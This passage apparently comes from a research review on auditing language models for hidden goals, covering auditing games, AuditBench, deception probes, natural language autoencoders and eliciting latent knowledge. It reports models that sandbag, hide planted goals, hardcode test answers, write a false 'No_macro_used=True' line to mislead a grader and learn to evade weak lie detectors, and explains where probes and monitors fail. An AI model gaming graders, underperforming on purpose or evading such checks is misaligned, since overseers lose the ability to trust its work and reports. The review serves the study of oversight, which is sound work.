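The probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model on many different tasks, and did much better on it than methods that used only its behaviour. But they also raised false alarms, because some harmless habits triggered them. The auditors had trouble calibrating the probes as well, since interpreting a score of 0.7 requires knowing what a model that isn't sandbagging would score on the same task. They couldn't tell how far to trust the probes and relied too heavily on transcripts and prompts, where the innocent models often seemed to be sandbagging.

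Training worked better. When the auditors trained a sandbagger on one correct answer from a test, it showed its full ability on that test. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This method would be hard to apply to the industrial planner's goals, because nobody can write a correct thirty-year programme for it to learn from.

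After the game, the two teams worked together on methods that the auditors hadn't tried, including sparse autoencoders and other probes. Some looked promising, but by then both teams knew which models had the hidden behavior. Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that these methods would have changed the result.

The game had only one team of auditors and ten models, including the practice round, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from it. The auditors accused three out of three innocent models, which is compatible at the 95% level with a false-alarm rate as low as 37%. They caught one out of two sandbaggers, which is compatible with almost any sensitivity. The team that built the models trained them directly to fool auditors, which may have made them harder to catch than models that learned to sandbag by accident. Still, the auditors suspected nearly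 every model despite having weeks of working time and full access to the models.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools across many models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

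Researchers trained four models for each of 14 behaviours, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and two from conversations in which a model showed it. Within each pair, one model then received mild training against confessing and the other received stronger training. This variety lets researchers test whether a tool works in general or only on models trained in a particular way.

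The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each audited model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Runs with a correct guess |
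|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. They move it out of its usual role as an assistant, where it has learned not to confess, and a helper model writes many different inputs for it. Without the helper, these tools did no better than chatting with the model alone.

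White-box tools, which use the model's activations, helped only on the easiest models. The researchers compared the average result of five of these tools with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| From documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
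| From conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A government auditing a new planner wouldn't know which of these groups, if any, the planner most resembled.

Some individual results were much better. Some models were trained to be sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when a user discussed specific laws. On one such model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs. When the behaviour was praising Anthropic's staff, none of the white-box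 tools helped, but making the model write users' messages worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated such users.

### Why good evidence can fail to help

An extra tool could make an auditor worse. Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool may produce accurate evidence about a hidden behaviour, but an agent with the tool may still fail to find the behaviour.

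Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did so. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often picked words the model would probably have used anyway.

Tools also distracted agents from better ideas. Agents that had read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

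Even when the agent saw good evidence, it could fail to work out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An inspector of the industrial planner could easily make a similar mistake. A feature for long supplier contracts might lead her to ask whether the contracts were legal, when the important question was who could leave them.

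Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and the researchers had to filter the white-box tools' output in several stages before it could use them. But the gap makes it risky to judge a tool by whether its output contains the right clue, because researchers who already know the answer will recognise the clue much more easily than an auditor who doesn't.

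### Asking the model to describe its own activations

Natural language autoencoders are pairs of models that turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation. Part of their appeal is that a description in plain words should be easier to use than a list of features.

To train one, researchers start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, called the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The second, called the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, training tries to make the average of

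L = |h − ĥ|²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, through rewards for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Nobody has to tell it what a correct description would be, which is fortunate, since nobody knows.

Training doesn't work well from a cold start, because the verbaliser has never met an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries of short texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured the results as the fraction of variance explained:

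1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's average error is 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. With the summaries alone, the autoencoders explained about 30% to 40%, and the main training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The unexplained variance could include a goal that rarely affects the activations, as it could with a sparse autoencoder.

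The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a description that seemed to be about gardening conveyed something else to the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But they think enough further training would probably produce a code.

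A more immediate problem is that the verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training didn't reduce that rate. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for example, it correctly described the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about broad themes were more reliable than those about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, and claims about a model's reasons might follow a different pattern.

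The verbaliser is a language model, so it can make its own inferences and describe something that isn't in the activation. An activation may also contain information that the model can't put into words. The researchers give the example of a model with a planted trigger, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical once a transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens. The industrial programme would be far longer, so inspectors would have to read samples. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, where a model has the chance to blackmail an engineer, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response. The model openly said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, because the samples mostly missed the passages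 where it said so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on the model from the 2025 game. Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with the autoencoder and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the chocolate as a known flaw of reward models.

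This result is impressive in that the agent found the motive without access to the documents that had caused it. But more than four in five runs failed even with the autoencoder. The researchers also knew which layer to examine, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model flaws there. Inspectors of a new planner wouldn't know which layer to choose, and the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. When the agent could search the documents that the model had read, it did well without the autoencoder, which was almost a distraction.

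### When the model won't explain itself

A white-box tool can appear useful only because the auditors didn't question the model well enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the games in *Pando* to separate this effect from any real contribution by the tool.

In one experiment, 720 copies of a small language model learned to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions honestly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give confident explanations based on facts the rule didn't use.

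An AI auditor then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It could also have the model's own explanation of those ten decisions or the output of one interpretability tool. These are some of the results, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Additional information | Honest explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
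| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it was honest. When it was silent or misleading, relevance patching, a gradient method, raised accuracy by about four or five points. Gradient methods calculate how much a small change to each part of the input would move the model's answer from yes towards no. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

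Zhong and colleagues' convincing explanation is that most of the other tools show what the model represents, for instance that the car is red, while a gradient shows whether the colour affects the decision. When the researchers used each tool's scores to distinguish facts in the rule from other facts, the gradient methods achieved an AUROC above 0.79, while sparse autoencoders scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

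The gains were still small. In models without explanations, relevance patching helped most when the rule used two or three facts, adding about six points. When the rule used four facts, all the AI auditors scored between about 57% and 61%, whatever tool they had. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, but this gained only one or two points over relevance patching. These models were much simpler than a planner, and their inputs labelled every fact that could matter. A gradient could show that the planner's choice of a site depends on the distance to the nearest competing supplier, but inspectors would still have to work out why.

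### Newer games

Two more recent experiments had better results, although neither was a full audit. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gave two language models three planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of mousse. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the part of each model's activations that a dictionary of features from other models couldn't explain. They then looked for features that were more active when the model pursued its objective than on ordinary prompts. Some of these features clearly referred to the mousse, and the planted behaviour disappeared when the researchers suppressed the features they had found. But the researchers used prompts that they knew would bring out the objective, and inspectors of the planner wouldn't know which prompts to compare.

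Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, indirectly audited 14 of the *AuditBench* models. For each model (the teacher), they trained a fresh copy of Llama (the student) to imitate its answers to ordinary chat questions. When pressed to name their hidden goals, the students confessed 65% of the time on average, compared with 22% for the teachers. The students' average uses the highest rate each one reached at any point in training.

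The students seemed to learn about the hidden behaviour faster than they learned to conceal it. One teacher became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its student was trained only on single replies, which can't show such a change, but still confessed to the behaviour in more than 80% of its answers. The method worked less well with a smaller student from a different base model, and with teachers given the stronger training against confessing.

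Prasanna and colleagues also tested an auditor that didn't know which behaviours were possible and could say there was nothing to find. From three randomly chosen answers, it identified at least the general topic of the behaviour in 78% of cases for students and 38% for teachers. To check for false confessions, the researchers trained students on a teacher with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, these students "confessed" at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, the rate was 16.5%, mainly because a model pressed to name a secret goal tends to invent one about keeping users engaged. The judge in this check already knew which behaviour to look for, so the results don't show how often an auditor without that knowledge would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none planted.

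### What the scores count

The percentages from these games are easy to mistake for the sensitivity of an audit, but they count different things:

| Game | Models with something planted | Innocent models | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | 1 | 0 | Finding the motive |
| UK sandbagging game, excluding practice | 2 | 3 | Giving the right verdict on a model |
| *AuditBench* | 56 | 0 | Naming the behaviour in one of ten guesses |
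| *Pando* | 720 | 0 | Predicting a model's decision |

The 58% from *AuditBench* is how often its agent found the planted behaviour. The agent knew that each model had one and had to make ten guesses in every run, so when it failed, it produced ten wrong guesses rather than a clean audit. It would also have made ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, so nobody can use these runs to calculate a false-alarm rate. Officials would need that rate, along with the sensitivity, to work out how strong the evidence from a clean audit is. Unlike the agent, inspectors of the industrial planner wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and they would have to decide when to stop looking.

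Tools that succeed in auditing games may not work on faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that three tools, including natural language autoencoders, did not help predict naturally occurring behaviour, although they had helped in auditing games.

To measure how reliable a clean audit is, researchers would have to mix models with and without hidden behaviours, let auditors report that they had found nothing, and count how many of the cleared models had hidden behaviours. The first phase of the UK game came closest, but the auditors cleared only one model, which was a sandbagger. One verdict is too few to estimate a rate, but agents now make larger games practical. Researchers could extend *AuditBench* by adding copies of Llama trained only on ordinary conversations and letting the agent answer that a model has no hidden behaviour.

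## How do we know the tools work on goals nobody planted?

Even a much larger game of this kind would use planted behaviours, but a hidden goal in the industrial planner would probably come from ordinary training.

Researchers would normally check a tool's reliability by running it on labelled cases and counting its mistakes. For a detector of hidden goals, they would need some models that everyone agrees are strategically hiding a goal nobody planted, and others that everyone agrees are not. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples of strategic deception, and that this is the main bottleneck for research on detecting it.

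### Three ways to mislabel a lie

A model can mislead people by reflex, as a stick insect fools birds without planning to. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may reliably mislead her only because her name triggers wrong answers, not because it is trying to make her believe something. If researchers then label these answers as strategic deception and use them to build a detector, it may detect reflexes instead.

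A model can also say something false because it is playing a part. In one honesty test, the prompt says that the model is a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House and must deal with a president who has heard about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the facility was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The test would label this answer dishonest. Yet when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may have been writing fiction for a researcher rather than trying to deceive anyone.

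Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to get any other answer. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was false but honest.

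EleutherAI, a research group, describes a lie-detection contest in which a model's consistent answers to repeated questions, given without pressure to lie, were treated as its beliefs. If the model later contradicted one of those answers, that counted as a lie. This way of labeling lies works only if pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes.

Animals are easier to study than language models because biologists have a good idea of what animals want. If a hungry dog runs to a cupboard, it probably believes there is food inside. With a language model, researchers are often unsure about both its beliefs and its aims, and in an ordinary conversation it only produces text. An agent that can spend money or edit files gives them more evidence, because its actions can contradict what it says.

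### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways to get better labels. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes are false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes, and role-play and changed beliefs would still confuse them.

Researchers could also take their labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about its intent. But a detector that matches these labels might respond only to deception that the model spells out. A more capable planner might not need to write its intentions down, or might leave them out to avoid detection.

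Another option is to plant a belief by training the model on documents that present it as fact, then teach the model to deny it. Researchers would have to check that the model had absorbed the belief, because this kind of training sometimes fails. The better they teach the model to deny the belief, the harder this is to check. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's assertions. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice even while denying that belief.

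Studying deception in ordinary use avoids artificial set-ups, but real cases have even more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all. A detector built on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. But nobody could show that it worked without examples of strategic deception, and the government would need that evidence before relying on the detector to approve a thirty-year programme.

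In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed how researchers had checked beliefs in seven families of model organisms. They found that existing organisms often didn't verifiably believe the opposite of what they said, which makes both the good and the bad results of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret. They warn that this may also apply to the models in *AuditBench* and the UK sandbagging game. They also built 13 new organisms and verified their hidden beliefs in the models' chains of thought. These are better test cases, but they only include models that write down what they are hiding.

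### What the high probe scores measured

Deception probes show why the labels matter. In 2024, Anthropic tested some on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

The researchers built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They took the difference between the model's activations when the answer was "no" and when it was "yes", and used it as the probe's direction. Although they used nothing about years or code, the probe separated prompts that would trigger bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

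Anthropic's control tests make this score less impressive. Probes built from questions about unrelated facts scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. The sleeper agent's activations on triggering prompts differed so much from those on other prompts that many directions could separate the two. Anthropic warned that this large difference might be a side effect of how its researchers planted the behaviour, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not have it. A natural hidden goal might therefore be harder to detect than the planted trigger was.

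In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on honest and dishonest instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on other examples of strategic deception. Several such studies cast the model as a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on inside information and then lie to its boss. Smith and colleagues question whether such a lie is deception or role-play.

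von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt many of these probes and tested them on role-play directly. They had models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. For example, the assistant says that the moon landing was real and the conspiracy theorist says that the government filmed it in Hollywood. The researchers count the second answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default. They acknowledge that it isn't a clear example of deception, but users would still be reading something false.

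If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can score well just by recognising the conspiracy theorist's prompt. The researchers therefore also tested the probes with both answers placed after that prompt. In a separate test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one followed it. For instance, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the probe's scores for "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

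| What the probe learned from | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (the sleeper-agent method) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after each answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
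| A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the older probes in the table scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the correct sum as the lie. They were therefore responding more to obedience than to truth. Such a probe might rate a planner as truthful if it followed every instruction but lied about why it had chosen a supplier.

The new probe did better because its training data included instructions to give false answers, which separated truth from obedience. But von Klinski and colleagues expect that other misleading patterns remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests that the researchers designed to expose such patterns, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

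### When honest examples are not enough

A probe can mislead even if all its training labels are correct. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one.

Suppose researchers train a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The true number there always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data isn't enough to tell which of the two the probe detects. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites, so if the probe's AUROC is A for the true number, it is 1 − A for the answer the model is supposed to give.

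Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma model until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored an average of 0.006 for the true number over three training runs. The same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the expected answer. A new probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals recovered the true number perfectly, so the first probe's low score could mislead an inspector into concluding that the model had erased or disguised the truth. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the new probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the number, so the new probe may only have been detecting a copy of it.

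Testing on more honest conversations wouldn't have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu found two probes that were both perfectly accurate on honest conversations but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same dishonest ones. Choosing between them required conversations in which the model was known to be lying. Inspectors of the industrial planner might have thousands of plans they believed were honest, but none they knew were dishonest.

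### Better training data

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes the failures to narrow training data and finds no fundamental limit on what probes can do. After Kumar added text in more varied styles to the training data, probes on two Gemma 3 models scored between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they hadn't been trained on. This is good evidence that a probe can learn to ignore style. But the experiment didn't test probes on a new kind of hidden goal, which is a bigger change than a new style.

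*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and finds that different ones work best for different kinds of deception. Using the single probe that did best overall raised AUROC by 0.032, while using the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain came from picking the probes after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that people could get much of it if they knew the kind of deception in advance. Inspectors worried that the planner might lie about its software could therefore use a probe suited to that lie.

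*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes the idea of broader data further, with 163,016 training transcripts from 28 families. It claims that its probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. It also tests them on seven models with planted hidden goals, on which the best earlier probe, from Cooney and colleagues, had scored 0.75. But this comparison includes only lies where the chain of thought shows the hidden goal, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well the probes work on goals that a model never writes down.

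Even a probe with a high AUROC can have a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) studies AI agents that use tools under pressure and sometimes falsify their results. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when its threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless steps, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

If the planner took 10,000 harmless steps to draft its programme, the stricter setting would still raise about 100 false alarms, and the looser one about 200. Inspectors would have to investigate each alarm, but they couldn't judge most of the steps on their merits.

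### Traces that planting leaves behind

Some planted goals are easy to find because of how researchers plant them. Researchers often train a model on tens of thousands of documents about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this training leaves traces of the subject in the model's activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text.

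The researchers ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, before and after the training that had planted the fault. They took the activations for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the difference between the two versions. They turned this difference into related words and used it to steer the model. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When the researchers added more of the difference to that model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote a heading about a cake-baking method.

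They gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 altered models had learned. After asking each model five questions, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did this for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent still reached 82% without asking any questions, so most of its advantage came from the traces.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, where a model relies too heavily on a peculiarity of its training data. If every training document is about cakes, the model predicts them better by always expecting cakes. To test this, they removed the trace from three models. All three got worse at predicting the documents used to plant the false facts, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

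General training to turn a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary text into the documents used to plant a belief also weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. But mixing sometimes weakened the planted belief too, especially in one small Llama model.

A natural hidden goal would probably come from training on many different tasks, so it might leave no such trace. If an auditing tool finds planted goals by detecting the trace, its success rate on them would overstate how well it works on the planner. This may partly explain why white-box tools in *AuditBench* helped most with behaviours that models had learned from documents, but nobody has shown that it does.

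### Goals that somebody trained a model to conceal

Planted goals can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and the UK team trained its sandbaggers to fool auditors. If a model developed a goal by accident and had no such training, auditing games would make the tools look worse than they are.

But developers could unintentionally train a model to conceal its goals. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training several Llama 3 models on simulated human preferences, with a lie detector to help identify deceptive answers. Training made the models more honest when the detector caught most lies, but deceptive when it missed many of them. An auditor who later used the same weak detector on such a deceptive model would be relying on a tool that the model had already learned to evade.

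These effects push in opposite directions, and their sizes depend on how a model was trained. Researchers therefore can't correct the detection rate from an auditing game by a fixed amount to get the rate for the planner.

### What internal evidence added to audits of real models

Developers also use these tools on models they intend to release and sometimes find faults that nobody planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, where they used natural language autoencoders to turn activations into text.

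In the best-confirmed case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian long before the switch, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the same early signs in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

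The researchers suspected that some training examples had paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They checked this by searching the training data and found such examples. The case shows that the tool can help explain a fault nobody planted. It was a much easier problem than finding a hidden goal, because anyone could see that the model was answering in the wrong language.

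Another case looked like deception at first. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. An auditor who saw only this conversation might suspect the model of planning to misreport the tool's output.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They mentioned deception only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how features influence an answer, also showed that the model had calculated a number ending in 91 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

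This evidence makes a harmless explanation more likely. It supports the claim about the early calculation better than the claim that there was no plan to deceive, because the second method confirmed the calculation directly. The case for no plan depends partly on what was absent from the descriptions, which can be incomplete.

The most worrying example comes from the audit of Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shorthand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The autoencoder described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

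This is much closer to strategic deception than a planted reflex is. The false line was in plain view, so researchers could tell from behaviour alone that something was wrong, and the internal evidence suggested why. To test whether the model meant to fool a grader, researchers could make it believe that the grader would run a reliable check for macros. A false label would then be useless, so a model using the label strategically should drop it, while a model that had only learned to add reassuring labels might keep it.

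Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' toy experiment on Opus 4.6 was of this general kind. They asked for an odd number while the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they steered its activations towards representing a penalty for even numbers, it gave odd numbers more often. But its behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and they couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model. The experiment supports the idea that models can act on unspoken beliefs about grading, but it doesn't show what Mythos Preview was doing with its false label.

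### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

The same researchers made the most systematic attempt to validate a tool without labels when they measured whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one run of the blackmail test, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to indicate that it suspected a test. Yet the autoencoder described the model as thinking that the scenario felt "constructed" and "designed to manipulate me".

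Nobody can look up what the model really believed. So the researchers changed things that ought to make it more or less suspicious, and checked whether the descriptions changed too:

- They compared tests with real use. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. In real coding sessions the rate was 4%, or 2 out of 50, and both of those conversations were about designing tests.
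- They steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. Signs of suspicion rose and fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the questions in 11 tests to sound more realistic. Signs of suspicion fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results are good evidence that the tool picks up real differences in suspicion, but they don't show how suspicious the model is. The rate depends partly on how many tokens the researchers sample, and a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test.

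The finding also makes good behaviour in those audit tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include the check in future audits.

Researchers could use the same approach for a hidden goal they already suspected. If they thought the planner wanted to control the grid, they could give it plans that offered more or less control and see whether the tool's output changed as expected.

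### Incidents as a check on audits

Harmful behaviour after a model's release might show whether its audit missed something. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 AI Security Institute report on a security incident as an example of AI systems manipulating real people to advance their objectives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already published their account of the two Anthropic audits in May, so we can't use it to check whether any audit anticipated that incident.

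The incident isn't proof of a hidden goal either. Suppose the industrial planner has to find cheaper steel, so it phones a supplier and pretends to be a government minister. The call would be deceptive and unauthorised, but the planner might be making it only to complete its assigned task. Investigators would have to find out whether it also had another goal, for instance by checking whether it kept making such calls when they no longer helped lower the price.

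To judge an audit by an incident, investigators would need to know what the auditors had tested and predicted. Suppose the planner misled a supplier by phone. If the auditors had never given it access to a phone, the call would show that their tests were too narrow, but it would be little evidence of whether their internal tools worked. If they had found that the planner misled graders and had warned that it might also mislead suppliers, the call would support their warning. A vague statement that the planner sometimes broke rules would be much harder to score, since almost any incident would seem to confirm it.

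A lack of incidents would be weak evidence that the audits worked. If the planner were slowly making the country dependent on its software, it might have no reason to do anything alarming for twenty years.

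## Do the methods still work when the planner is smarter than its auditors?

Apart from the chess programs, most of the models in these experiments were no better at planning than the people who examined them. A superhuman planner would add three difficulties. It might use concepts that people don't have. It would produce far more activation data than people could read, so other AI systems would have to do most of the auditing. And if developers favoured planners whose readings showed no hidden goal, they could end up with one whose readings no longer revealed its goal.

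### Reporting what the planner knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage, the predictor has to represent the screen, so it has the information that the diamond is gone, but people watching the footage still see a diamond.

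The developers would like to ask the predictor what it knows. They could train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train it only on cases where they think they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge | Reporter that imitates a human observer |
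|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond and sets up the screen | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give different answers only when there is a screen. If the training data accidentally included such a case, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the reporter that imitates them.

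The government would face the same problem if it asked whether the country could replace the planner's software in year twenty-five. A reporter that imitated people would give the answer ministers would reach from the official statistics, even if the planner's activations contained the information that those statistics would be misleading.

Christiano and colleagues explain why the translator might not be simpler than a reporter that imitates a human observer, in which case training might not find it first. The translator has to convert the predictor's model of the world into human terms, which gets harder as that model grows more detailed and less like ours. Imitating a human observer stays about as hard as before, so a more capable predictor could make training more likely to produce the imitator. The researchers propose several ways to train the translator, and for each they describe a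 case in which it could fail. These are worst-case arguments, so they don't show that ordinary training would go wrong.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, from EleutherAI, reports a more encouraging experiment with language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even then, simple probes on the middle layers usually found the right answer. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between prompts where the model was truthful and prompts where it wasn't, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can give a false answer and still represent the true one in a form that a probe can read. But the researchers knew every answer, and the questions used ordinary human concepts.

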